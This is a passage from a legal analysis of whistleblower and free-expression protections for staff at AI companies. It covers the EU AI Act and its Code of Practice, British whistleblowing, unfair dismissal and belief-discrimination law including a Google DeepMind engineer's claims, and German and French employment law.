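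An employee who needs to show a breach of EU law to be protected may be able to rely on Article 55 of the AI Act when a company breaks its own safety policy. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, can support this argument. Companies that follow the code must give the AI Office a framework describing how they manage severe risks (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). If a company releases a model that exceeds the framework's danger threshold for cyberattacks, an evaluator can reasonably argue that the company has failed to reduce a systemic risk as Article 55 requires.

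An employee may find it harder to show that the company broke its framework at all. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. She therefore has a better case if she can cite a specific promise in the version that applied at the time.

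The Code also deals with staff who raise concerns. Its chapter on safety and security asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture and gives examples of what this looks like:

- Staff know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so.
- The company acts appropriately on internal reports.
- It tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year.
- It does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe is true.

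The last example goes further than the Directive because it refers to risks, whether or not they involve a breach. A researcher who reports a lawful but dangerous model to the AI Office could cite this example if her company had signed the Code. But the example only describes good practice, and she probably could not sue over it. The 2026 amendment describes the codes as having "limited legal effect". The Code may be more useful to the AI Office, which could ask a company why it dismissed someone who had reported a risk.

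By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI had signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land notes, but the AI Act's duties still apply to it.

### Military work and the pace of development

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems that companies supply, or governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. AIWI's list of anonymous disclosures includes one about a request that the Pentagon made to Anthropic in January 2026. An engineer in Europe who disclosed a similar request from a defence ministry would probably have no breach of the Act to report. But the Act still covers the civilian use of a model that a company sells to both an army and the public, so an engineer on the military contract could report that the public model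 is poorly secured.

The AI Act does not limit the pace of AI development or require a company to wait until scientists understand its models better. A researcher who fears that AI is developing too fast can therefore use the Directive only if she can connect her concern with a particular duty. For example, she alleges a breach of Article 55 if she reports that her company never assessed whether a model on the EU market could escape human control. Her view that nobody should build such models is an opinion, and rewording it as an allegation is not enough, because she needs reasonable grounds to believe that the company skipped the assessment. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights may still protect the opinion.

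The Council of Europe's new AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, does not fill this gap. It opened for signature in September 2024. It will enter into force only after five signatories ratify it, including three Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so all three required member ratifications were still missing.

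No article of the convention deals specifically with whistleblowers. The EU has also declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so an employee at an AI company in the EU would still need to rely on Article 87.

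## Britain: whistleblowing, unfair dismissal and protected belief

Britain left the European Union before the deadline for implementing the Whistleblower Directive, so an engineer in London cannot rely on the Directive or on Article 87 of the AI Act. If her employer dismisses her for speaking out, she can bring up to three claims in an employment tribunal: that it punished her for a protected disclosure, that the dismissal was unfair under the ordinary rules, and that it discriminated against her for a belief. The whistleblowing claim suits many AI concerns better than the Directive does, because it covers dangers to health or safety even when nobody has broken a law.

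### What a worker can disclose

Parliament wrote the whistleblowing rules in 1998 and inserted them into the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland. Under section 43B, a disclosure qualifies if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of these things, in the past, in the present or as a likely future event:

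- a criminal offence
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to someone's health or safety
- damage to the environment
- sexual harassment, which Parliament added with effect from April 2026
- deliberate concealment of information about any of the above

The failure can happen in any country, so an engineer in London can report what her company's American parent does in California or what a customer does in a war zone. She can be protected even if she is wrong about the facts or the law, as long as her belief was reasonable. In *Babula v. Waltham Forest College* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a worker who reports a suspected crime can be protected even if no such crime exists.

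The employee must disclose information, not just an opinion. The Court of Appeal explained in *Kilraine v. Wandsworth* (2018) that a statement needs enough factual content to tend to show one of the listed failures. "Our models are dangerous" would probably fail that test, while "The released model gave working help with cyberattacks in 40 of 100 trials" would probably pass. The information does not have to be secret, because drawing someone's attention to facts they already know also counts.

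In 2013 Parliament added the public interest condition to keep out purely private disputes, and removed a requirement of good faith. The leading case on the condition is *Chesterton v. Nurmohamed* (2017). Mohamed Nurmohamed, a senior manager at a London estate agency, complained that the company was misstating its accounts to reduce the commission it paid to about 100 managers, including himself. The company said this was a private dispute about pay. The Court of Appeal ruled for Nurmohamed, holding that workers must reasonably believe the disclosure is in the public interest, but that the public interest need not be their main motive. Tribunals decide whether the belief was reasonable by considering how many people the wrongdoing affects, which of their interests are harmed and how badly, how serious and deliberate the wrongdoing is, and who is responsible.

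A warning that a widely used model is unsafe should meet this condition easily. An engineer's complaint that the company has cancelled her own share options probably would not, unless she could show that it treats many staff the same way. Some critics find the test vague, but the government thinks employers rarely dispute it in practice, according to National Law Review.

### A small chance of catastrophe

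The word "likely" is a bigger obstacle, because many AI researchers fear disasters that they consider improbable. In *Kraus v. Penna* (2003), a human resources consultant warned a client company that its planned redundancies could break employment law, and lost his engagement. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the information had to tend to show that a breach was more probable than not, and that a possibility or a risk was not enough.

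Read literally, that would exclude an evaluator who thinks a new model has a 3% chance of helping someone kill thousands of people. But *Kraus* concerned the likely breach of a legal obligation. For health and safety, the test in the Act is whether someone is likely to be "endangered", which is different from being harmed. A driver who speeds past a school at the end of the day endangers the children, even though most such drives injure nobody. On this reading, the evaluator has to believe that the release will probably expose people to serious danger, but not that the danger will probably end in deaths. If the company has already released the model, she can say that it is endangering people now, without relying on the word "likely".

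She could also challenge *Kraus* itself. In *SCA Packaging v. Boyle* (2009), a disability case, the House of Lords read "likely" to mean "could well happen", a lower standard than "more probable than not". That decision does not bind a tribunal in a whistleblowing case, but a higher court might find it persuasive.

The evaluator could also rely on the rule about legal obligations. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect the public from risks that their business creates, as far as is reasonably practicable. In a 1993 case about legionella bacteria at London's Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that prosecutors needed to prove only a possibility of danger to the public. If this duty covers the release of a dangerous model, the evaluator can say that a breach is likely even though a disaster is not. No court seems to have applied the duty to AI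 models, and a company would object that the 1974 Act was meant for physical hazards. The evaluator could fairly answer that she needs only a reasonable belief that the duty applies.

These arguments work better for a specific danger with evidence behind it, such as a model that gives usable instructions for a weapon after its safeguards fail, than for a general forecast that AI may one day escape human control. An employer would reply that the word "likely" would exclude nothing if every remote possibility counted as a danger, and a tribunal would probably agree. The evaluator would also need some basis for her 3% estimate, such as test results or published research, because a tribunal has to decide whether her belief was reasonable.

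### The employer, a regulator and the press

A qualifying disclosure is protected only if the worker makes it to a permitted recipient. Protect's *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, an annotated guide from the main British whistleblowing charity, lists six kinds of disclosure. The three that matter most to AI staff are disclosures to the employer, to a "prescribed person" (usually a regulator), and to anyone else, including the press.

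A worker who reports a concern to her employer does not have to meet any further conditions, and the same applies if she reports it to an outsider under a procedure the employer has authorised. So if an AI company's policy lets staff take safety concerns to an independent expert body, as the signers of the 2024 open letter demanded, British law treats a report to that body as a report to the company. An employee of a testing contractor can also report an AI company's failings directly to that company.

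To report to a regulator, the worker must reasonably believe that the matter is within its remit and that the information is "substantially true". She generally does not have to tell her employer first, as Legal 500's *What The Government’s Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026) notes.

It is hard for AI staff to find the right regulator. The official list has more than 90 entries, but in 2025 it included no body specifically for AI. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, was not on it. An employee therefore has to find a listed body whose existing remit covers her concern. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes reports about personal data, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes reports about the mistreatment of consumers. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Whistleblowing* records that the ICO received 252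 whistleblowing disclosures in the year to March 2024 and the CMA received 32 in the following year. The Health and Safety Executive's remit includes dangers to the public that arise from people's work, so it is the most natural choice for concerns about a dangerous model, though it has little experience with such concerns. Members of the House of Commons are also on the list, for any matter that another listed body covers.

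If she goes to the AI Security Institute without her employer's authority, she must meet the same conditions as if she had gone to a newspaper. Under section 43G of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, she must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. One of the following must also apply:

- She has already disclosed substantially the same information to her employer or a prescribed person.
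- She reasonably believes that her employer will retaliate if she tells the employer or a prescribed person.
- No prescribed person covers the matter, and she reasonably believes that the employer will hide or destroy evidence if she reports internally.

A tribunal judging whether the whistleblower acted reasonably considers who received the information, how serious the failure is and whether it is continuing. It also considers whether the disclosure breaches a duty of confidentiality that the employer owes to someone else, such as a customer, and what the employer or regulator did about any earlier report. Disclosure to a government institute that employs AI safety experts is much easier to defend than disclosure to a journalist.

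Section 43H relaxes these conditions for an "exceptionally serious" failure. The worker can then go straight to an outsider, although she must still believe that the information is substantially true, seek no personal gain and act reasonably. A well-supported warning that a model could cause mass deaths is an obvious candidate. Section 43H can cover a lawful danger, as long as the worker meets the "likely" requirement. The comparable exception in the Whistleblower Directive, for imminent danger to the public, applies only if the danger comes from a breach of EU law.

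A worker who commits a crime by making a disclosure, such as an engineer who reveals secret defence work in breach of the Official Secrets Acts, has no whistleblowing protection. An ordinary confidentiality clause, by contrast, is void under section 43J so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that Google told its British staff in November 2026 that it would not enforce its ban on disparagement against people who criticise it after leaving.

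### How human rights law widened the statute

The whistleblowing rules protect "workers", a wider group than employees. This group includes agency staff and many freelancers who do the work personally, but not people who are genuinely in business for themselves. *Gilham v. Ministry of Justice* (2019) showed that courts can extend the definition when it conflicts with the European Convention on Human Rights.

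Claire Gilham, a district judge in Warrington, complained to senior judges and court managers that spending cuts had left judges overworked and without secure courtrooms. She said that colleagues then bullied and ignored her until she became ill. Three courts rejected her whistleblowing claim at the outset because judges hold an office and have no contract of employment.

The Supreme Court agreed that she had no contract but unanimously ruled in her favour. Whistleblowing is a form of expression under Article 10, and Article 14 forbids states to discriminate in how they secure Convention rights. The law treated judges worse than other people who report wrongdoing at work, and the government could not identify a legitimate aim for this. Section 3 of the Human Rights Act 1998 requires courts to interpret statutes compatibly with the Convention as far as they can, so the Supreme Court read the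 definition of a worker to include judges.

The same reasoning might help others who are not ordinary employees of an AI company, such as its board members. It did not help job applicants in *Sullivan v. Isle of Wight Council* (2025), where the Court of Appeal refused to extend the rules to them. Protect called the judgment disappointing and urged Parliament to change the law. Among applicants, only those for certain National Health Service jobs are currently protected. A safety researcher who discovers something alarming during an interview at an AI company therefore has less protection in London than in Paris, where the Directive covers applicants.

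### Ordinary unfair dismissal

A researcher who posts that her company is moving too fast has disclosed no information, so she will usually need a claim other than whistleblowing. An employee who has worked for the employer long enough can challenge any dismissal as unfair. The employer must then show a reason that the Employment Rights Act 1996 accepts, such as misconduct, and must have acted reasonably in treating it as sufficient grounds for dismissal.

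For most dismissals up to the end of 2026, an employee needs two years' service to claim unfair dismissal. The Employment Rights Act 2025 reduces this to six months in January 2027, according to Mishcon de Reya. The change will particularly help AI staff, because many change jobs often and most AI companies have grown quickly. No minimum period applies if the main reason for the dismissal relates to the employee's political opinions. Parliament created that exception after Britain lost *Redfearn v. United Kingdom* (2012), in which a bus company had dismissed a driver who was a councillor for a far-right party. A belief that the state should halt AI development seems political, unlike a complaint about a manager's deadlines. The exception removes only the service requirement, so the employee must still win the claim.

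An employee cannot sue a private company directly for breaching the Convention, but *X v. Y* (2004) allows her to rely on it indirectly in an unfair dismissal claim. A charity that worked with young offenders had dismissed an employee after learning that the police had cautioned him for a sexual act with another man in a public toilet. He relied on his right to private life. He lost because the Court of Appeal held that this right did not cover an act in a public place, but the court also explained how tribunals should handle such arguments. They first ask whether the dismissal falls within a Convention right that the state must protect between private parties. If it does, they ask whether the interference with that right was justified. The dismissal is unfair if the only reason for it was an unjustified interference with the right.

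Under this approach, the Article 10 case law from *Fuentes Bobo* to *Dede* becomes relevant in a British tribunal. The tribunal should consider the words, the motive, the harm and whether a lighter penalty would have been enough. In practice, employers still have considerable latitude, because the tribunal may not substitute its own view and asks only whether the dismissal was within the range of responses open to a reasonable employer. In *Turner v. East Midlands Trains* (2012), the Court of Appeal thought this test was strict enough to protect the right to private life.

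An employment tribunal applied these ideas to a technology company in *Crisp v. Apple Retail* (2011). Apple had dismissed a shop worker for mocking its products in Facebook posts that only his friends could see. The tribunal accepted that his freedom of expression was at stake, but it found the dismissal fair because Apple had clearly told staff that such comments could harm its image. The decision does not bind other tribunals, and it is hard to reconcile with *Herbai v. Hungary* (2019), in which the European Court of Human Rights required a real explanation of how the words could do harm. A researcher who writes about public safety also has a much stronger claim to free expression than an employee who mocks his employer's products, though her employer would probably still rely on its social media policy.

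### When an opinion about AI is a protected belief

The Equality Act 2010 forbids employers to discriminate against people because of a religious or philosophical belief. Employees need no minimum length of service to claim, and the Act also covers job applicants. The main dispute is usually about which beliefs count.

In *Grainger v. Nicholson* (2009), a property company had made its head of sustainability, Tim Nicholson, redundant. He said the real reason was his conviction that people must change how they live to prevent catastrophic climate change. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that such a conviction could qualify. It set five conditions:

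1. The person genuinely holds the belief.
2. It is a belief, and more than an opinion based on the information available at the time.
3. It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
4. It has a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
5. It is worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity, and does not conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

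Few beliefs fail the fifth condition, because the appeal tribunal held in *Forstater v. CGD Europe* (2021) that it excludes only the most extreme views, such as Nazism. The second condition is the hardest for AI staff to meet. It comes from the case of Andrew McClintock, a magistrate who objected to placing children with same-sex couples because he thought there was too little research on how the children would fare. The appeal tribunal treated this as an opinion that better evidence could change.

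Many statements about AI risk are of that kind. A researcher who thinks current safety tests are inadequate, but would change her mind if they improved, holds an opinion. She is more likely to have a protected belief if she is convinced that nobody has the right to risk humanity's survival, and if this conviction guides how she lives and where she works. *Grainger* supports her claim. Nicholson's belief also rested on scientific predictions, and it qualified because of the moral duties he drew from them. Pacifism and opposition to complicity in war crimes should qualify even more easily.

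The law does not protect every way of expressing a protected belief. The leading authority is now *Higgs v. Farmor's School* (2025). Kristie Higgs, who worked in pastoral care and administration at a secondary school, shared Facebook posts that attacked primary school teaching about same-sex marriage and gender identity. After one parent complained, the school dismissed Higgs for gross misconduct. Parts of the posts were insulting, but other people had written most of the words. The school had no evidence that its reputation had suffered, and nobody suggested that she had mistreated a pupil.

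The Court of Appeal held that dismissing an employee merely because the employer or a third party dislikes a belief she has expressed is unlawful discrimination and cannot be justified. If the employer objects to how she expressed the belief, it must show that something about the manner was objectively objectionable and that dismissal was a proportionate response. The school failed to show this, and the Court called the dismissal unquestionably disproportionate.

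This protects an employee more than the ordinary law of unfair dismissal does, because the employer has to prove that its response was proportionate. Falling within the range of reasonable responses is not enough. However, Higgs had said nothing about her own school. An AI engineer who campaigns in the office against her employer's contracts affects its business and her colleagues much more directly, so a tribunal may accept that the company had to respond. It would then consider the tone, the audience, the disruption and whether a warning would have been enough.

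### The engineer at Google DeepMind

A former research engineer in Google DeepMind's London office is relying on all of these routes. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. The engineer, who is of Palestinian heritage and has not made his name public, emailed colleagues about the change and helped organise a petition against it, which several hundred of them signed. He also encouraged colleagues to join a union and left flyers in the office. The flyers carried the claim that Google provided military AI to forces committing genocide and the question "Is your paycheck worth this?", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Accused of Retaliation After Reportedly Sacking Employee*.

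He has brought claims against Google for unfair dismissal, belief discrimination and whistleblowing detriment. According to *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower*, a statement by Foxglove, the campaign group supporting him, human resources staff met him and gave him the strong impression that they wanted him to stop criticising the change or linking Google to the war in Gaza. He then distributed more flyers and posters and lost his job.

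A Google spokesperson told the magazine Computer Weekly that this account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that Google would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions in line with its policies (*Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*). Google also says he resigned, which he denies, according to press accounts of a report in The Guardian. Foxglove puts the dismissal in October 2025, while Computer Weekly and NDTV's *AI Engineer Says Google Fired Him After Protest Over Israel Deals* put it in September. A tribunal will need the exact date because the time limit for bringing a claim depends on it. The press reported the claim in May 2026, and no ruling had been reported as of early December.

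Whether he resigned matters most to the unfair dismissal claim. If he did, he would have to prove that Google had breached his contract so seriously that he was entitled to leave, because the law treats resigning over such a breach as a dismissal. The shorter qualifying period comes too late for him, so he also needs two years' service unless his dismissal related to his political opinions.

His whistleblowing claim depends on an unusual argument. Foxglove says he was warning colleagues and managers that Google was breaching a legal obligation to prevent genocide. Google can answer that the Genocide Convention imposes that obligation on states, and that its cloud contract with Israel was not aimed at sensitive military work. He might do better to rely on the first item in section 43B, which covers criminal offences, including war crimes. A disclosure can concern crimes that anyone commits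 anywhere, and a reasonable belief is enough. Telling a manager is clearly a disclosure to the employer, but leaving a flyer for another engineer may not be, in which case he would have to meet the stricter conditions for telling outsiders. His emails may help him more than the flyers, if they reached managers and contained facts about who was using Google's technology and how.

The belief claim looks the strongest. He says he believes that no one should be complicit in war crimes, which seems to meet all the *Grainger* conditions. Google will probably say that it objected to his conduct rather than his belief. The question about paychecks accused colleagues of taking money for something terrible, and some of them must have resented it. But it was a rhetorical question about a matter of great public concern, and milder than some of the posts in *Higgs*. Google's better argument would be that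 he carried on after human resources had spoken to him. That argument is stronger if they told him to stop leaving flyers on desks, which concerns the manner of his protest, than if they told him to stop linking Google to Gaza, which concerns the belief itself.

### Choosing a claim

An employee can bring several claims at once, and a careful lawyer usually will. The table shows which claim suits some common acts best.

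| What the worker does | Most suitable claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a manager that a model failed a safety test | Protected disclosure | She must give facts and reasonably believe that they show a present or likely danger or breach. |
| Sends the test results to a regulator | Protected disclosure | The matter must seem to fall within that regulator's remit. |
| Gives the results to a newspaper | Protected disclosure | She usually needs an earlier report, a fear of retaliation or an exceptionally serious danger. |
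| Posts that the company is moving too fast | Unfair dismissal | She may lack the required service, and the employer has some latitude. |
| Campaigns at work against military contracts | Belief discrimination | The employer may have a fair objection to her methods. |
| Refuses on principle to join a weapons project | Belief discrimination | The employer may be able to justify requiring the work. |
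| Recruits colleagues to a union | Dismissal for union activities, a separate claim under a 1992 Act | She must do it outside working hours or with the employer's consent. |

Unlike ordinary unfair dismissal claims, whistleblowing and belief claims also cover harm short of dismissal, such as a demotion or a move to a worse team.

### The government's 2026 consultation

On 12 October 2026, the government opened a consultation on the whistleblowing rules, which it describes as its most comprehensive review of them since 1998. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027, and the government expects to respond later that year. The law has not changed yet. Slaughter and May's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) notes that the consultation draws on an independent review from July 2025.

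The government asks whether the list in section 43B is adequate for AI. Stephenson Harwood's *The UK Government's New Consultation On Whistleblowing* (2026) reports that the consultation mentions increasingly capable frontier models and possible risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure. The argument against a new category is that the existing ones are already broad, as Howard Kennedy's *Whistleblowing* (2026) acknowledges, and most threats to public safety also endanger someone's health. A new category would add more protection where harm is harder to trace to injured people, such as when a foreign state steals a model. It would help AI staff most if Parliament worded it to cover serious risks, because repeating the word "likely" would leave the problem from *Kraus* unsolved. Parliament could make the change in the general law or in a separate AI bill, and AIWI's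 *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) has recommendations for both.

Another question is whether workers who report to a regulator should still have to believe that their information is substantially true. Howard Kennedy says this condition may deter people from going to regulators, but that without it regulators might receive more speculative allegations. For AI, the argument for removing it is fairly strong, because an engineer often sees only part of the evidence and a regulator can obtain the rest. The engineer would still need a reasonable belief that her information tends to show a danger or a breach, so the law would still not protect rumours.

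The government is also considering whether to require employers to have whistleblowing procedures. It could merely improve its guidance, or require all public employers, and private ones with at least 50 employees, to run an effective procedure and follow up reports, with civil penalties if they do not. An AI company with powerful technology but only 40 staff would remain exempt. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime* (2026), employers would have to assess whether a report has merit but would not have to investigate every one formally. Supporters say that some employers have no procedure or a poor one. Stephenson Harwood notes that a legal duty would set clear minimum standards but could raise costs and reduce flexibility. Slaughter and May expects a limited effect, since most large and medium-sized companies already have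 procedures.

Some campaigners want an independent Office of the Whistleblower that would receive reports and pass them to the right regulator. The government's initial view is that this is unnecessary. Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) reports that the government instead suggests an AI tool to help people search the list. Such a tool would be of little use to someone whose concern falls outside every regulator's remit. Adding the AI Security Institute to the list would help AI staff more.

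Finally, the government asks whether telling a trade union official should be a separate protected route. At present, a worker who tells a union official usually has to meet the same conditions as someone who tells the press, unless the official is giving legal advice or the employer has authorised the report. A separate route would let workers get help before deciding whether to make a formal report. Employers may object that a union could use confidential information in pay negotiations. Parliament could meet that objection by protecting the worker while requiring the union to keep the information confidential.

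On 2 November 2026, a few days after new rules on union access took effect, Google announced an agreement that lets the union Prospect meet and recruit staff in its British offices. The agreement covers about 7,000 employees but not those at DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. Google had declined to recognise two other unions at DeepMind, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. On 12 November, the two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which cites a report in WIRED.

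Recognition would not give the unions a say over military contracts. They have asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that business strategy is outside the scope of bargaining. But many staff joined the unions because of those contracts, and they are likely to take their concerns to union officials first. An engineer who does this today should describe the problem without handing over internal documents, or ask to speak to the union's lawyer, because a disclosure made to obtain legal advice is protected without further conditions.

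## Germany, France, Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland

Legal protection for AI staff who speak out in Europe depends heavily on the country where they work. Mistral AI has its headquarters in Paris, several American AI companies run their European business from Dublin, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic employ researchers in Zurich. Germany, France, Ireland and the Netherlands must meet the minimum rules of the EU's Whistleblower Directive but may go further. Switzerland is outside the EU and isn't bound by the directive. All five countries let employees criticise their employers within limits, but they differ much more in how they protect employees who report dangers that break no law. The French, Irish and Dutch whistleblower statutes can cover such reports, the German one generally does not, and Switzerland has no general whistleblower statute.

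### Germany

Article 5 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, gives everyone the right to express opinions, within the limits of general laws and other people's honour. It binds the state and applies to private employers only indirectly. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) explained how in 1958, in a case about Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official who had called for a boycott of a film by a director who had made Nazi propaganda. A civil court had forbidden the boycott calls as contrary to good morals, and the Constitutional Court overturned that ruling. According to the headnotes of its *Lüth-Urteil*, basic rights express values that apply to every area of law, and civil judges must give effect to them, especially through broadly worded rules ("general clauses") like the one on good morals.

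The main general clauses in employment law are the two that the Berlin judges applied to the nurse Brigitte Heinisch. The rule that a dismissal needs a social justification protects employees only after six months in the job and in workplaces with more than ten staff, so it does not cover some AI start-ups. Their employees can still rely on a Civil Code rule against penalising staff for lawfully exercising their rights.

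German employees may criticise their employer sharply and in public. In 2014 the Federal Labour Court ruled for a worker at a packaging company who had said in a union video on YouTube that machines lacked safety equipment and that there were no skilled staff. The court took him to be explaining why the workers needed a works council, the elected body that represents staff, rather than literally claiming that nobody was trained. An AI engineer who tells an interviewer that her company has "no safety culture" could ask a court to interpret her words just as generously.

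However, the German Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) refused in *1 BvR 2727/19* (2020) to hear the complaint of an employee who had lost his job for a racist insult to a colleague, finding no violation of Article 5.

The leading decision on reporting an employer to prosecutors, issued by the Constitutional Court on 2 July 2001, does not rest on Article 5. Haufe's *Staatsanwaltschaftliches Ermittlungsverfahren* reproduces the text. The employee had worked since 1967 for a firm of 58 people that planned urban development and traffic for a city. In October 1996 prosecutors began investigating irregularities in the firm's city contracts. They called him in as a witness and asked for documents, and he gave them papers he had collected while on the works council, without telling the firm. The prosecutors closed the case in January 1998. The firm learned from their file what he had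 done and dismissed him without notice.

A labour court ruled for the employee, but the appeal judges in Hamm reversed its judgment. They said he had gone to the prosecutors voluntarily, had never tried to resolve the matter internally, and had made baseless accusations, since the prosecutors had closed the case. The Constitutional Court found that the Hamm judges had ignored or even inverted much of the evidence. It relied on the general freedom of action in Article 2 of the Basic Law, together with the rule of law. It reasoned that testifying is a civic duty and that the state cannot run a working system of criminal justice if people lose their jobs for testifying. The Court added that even an employee who approaches prosecutors voluntarily should not normally face instant dismissal, unless she knowingly or recklessly makes false statements.

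Two years later the Federal Labour Court ruled more favourably for employers. According to the headnote in Haufe's *Kündigung wegen Strafanzeige*, other circumstances can make an employee's criminal complaint a serious breach of contract even if she said nothing knowingly or recklessly false. These decisions are of little use to someone worried about a danger that breaks no law, since prosecutors deal only with crimes.

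### Germany's list of breaches

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023 replaced much of this case law with a list. Norton Rose Fulbright describes the list as exhaustive. The German parliament's research service, in Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Der persönliche und sachliche Anwendungsbereich der Whistleblower-Richtlinie und des deutschen Hinweisgeberschutzgesetzes* (2026), divides it into three groups:

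- all criminal offences
- breaches punishable by a fine, if the rule protects life, limb, health or the rights of employees and their representatives
- all breaches of German or EU law in certain areas, such as product safety and data protection, whether or not they carry a penalty

The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), Germany's law implementing the AI Act, added breaches of the Act as a separate item on the list of breaches that employees are protected for reporting. The law came into force on 29 July 2026, four days before Article 87 of the AI Act began to apply. The new item covers a breach of any provision of the AI Act, even one that carries no fine. An employee in Germany therefore does not have to argue about whether Article 87 by itself binds a private employer.

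She does have to choose the right recipient. The same law makes the Federal Network Agency Germany's main AI supervisor and the central office for complaints about breaches of the AI Act. But the Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who use an internal reporting office or one of the external offices it designates, and for most subjects the external office is at the Federal Office of Justice. The July law did not change this. An employee who only fills in the Network Agency's complaint form may therefore not have made a protected report. Reporting to the Federal Office of Justice is safer. So is reporting to the EU's AI Office, because the German Act also protects reports to EU bodies about breaches of EU law.

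The Act generally does not cover dangers that are lawful or, as Covington's *German Whistleblower Protection Act* (2024) points out, breaches of a company's own rules. This excludes most voluntary AI safety policies. An employee can bring such a concern within the Act's list in two ways. She can argue that the conduct defeats the purpose of a listed rule, which the Act, like the Directive, treats as a breach. Or she can argue that the danger will probably lead to a crime. In 1990 the Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the convictions of managers who had kept selling a leather spray after customers reported breathing problems. Managers who keep selling an AI product after learning that it injures people might commit the same offence, even if no AI law forbids the sale. This argument is much weaker before anyone has been hurt, because the employee must reasonably believe that the offence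 is very likely.

If neither argument works, she must rely on the general clauses and the six criteria of the European Court of Human Rights. In their bill for the Act, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2023), the coalition parties acknowledged that these vague criteria left whistleblowers at considerable risk. The Act removed that risk only for the breaches it lists.

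Other countries define the scope of protection differently. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, Slovakia's statute covers "anti-social activities" that harm society without breaking the law, and Poland lets a company extend the statutory protection to breaches of its own ethical standards.

### France

Article L. 1121-1 of the French Labour Code forbids restrictions on employees' freedoms unless the nature of the job justifies them and they are proportionate to their aim. In the most famous case, Dunlop dismissed Alain Clavaud, a worker at one of its tyre factories, after he described his night shifts to the newspaper *L'Humanité*. In 1988 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, upheld the annulment of his dismissal.

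Such cases led the court to the rule that employees have freedom of expression inside and outside the company unless they abuse it by using insulting, defamatory or excessive language. The rule favoured employees, because a judge who found no such language normally had to rule for them without considering how much the words had upset the employer. In December 2024, the Cour de cassation (2024) overturned a ruling against a man whose emails to his manager and colleagues were sarcastic and defiant, because the appeal judges had not identified any abusive terms. CMS's *Refuser de participer aux séminaires et aux pots de fin de semaine* recounts how the rule also protected a man whose employer dismissed him partly for refusing to accept its "fun and pro" values, which encouraged various excesses.

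The court changed its method on 14 January 2026. *Liberté d'expression du salarié et pouvoir disciplinaire*, published by UNML, an association of French youth employment centres, reports that three judgments that day set aside the notion of abuse and that judges must now weigh the competing interests. Employees keep their freedom of expression, but a judge can no longer decide the case solely on whether they used insults.

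The new method brings France closer to the approach of the European Court of Human Rights. An AI researcher who loses her temper in a post about a dangerous release may now win if the subject is important enough and dismissal was too harsh. But a researcher who posts politely can no longer be sure of winning, because her employer may show that the post did serious harm and that the sanction was mild. The old rule made it easier for employees to predict, before speaking, whether they would be protected.

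The court has also become stricter about what counts as expression. In one of its January cases, Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi N°23-17.946* (2026), an association had dismissed an employee for disloyalty, citing among other examples an email in which she asked the association's president about her manager's travel. The court agreed with the appeal judges that her conduct was not an exercise of free expression, so the dismissal was not void on that ground. CMS's *Liberté d'expression* reports a similar judgment from 11 February 2026, in which the employer's letter mentioned an employee's anger over pay decisions only as a sign that she did not want to do her job.

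CMS, a law firm that acted in the February case, welcomes the change. It argues that employees had been using freedom of expression to have dismissals for poor work annulled. It cites a November 2024 judgment in which a woman dismissed over a botched assignment won because the employer had also reproached her for disputing its assessment of her skills. The complaint is reasonable, but the new approach also gives employers an incentive to describe unwelcome speech as a bad attitude. If an AI company dismisses an evaluator for being "negative and uncooperative" and its only examples are her warnings about a model, a judge should treat the case as one about speech.

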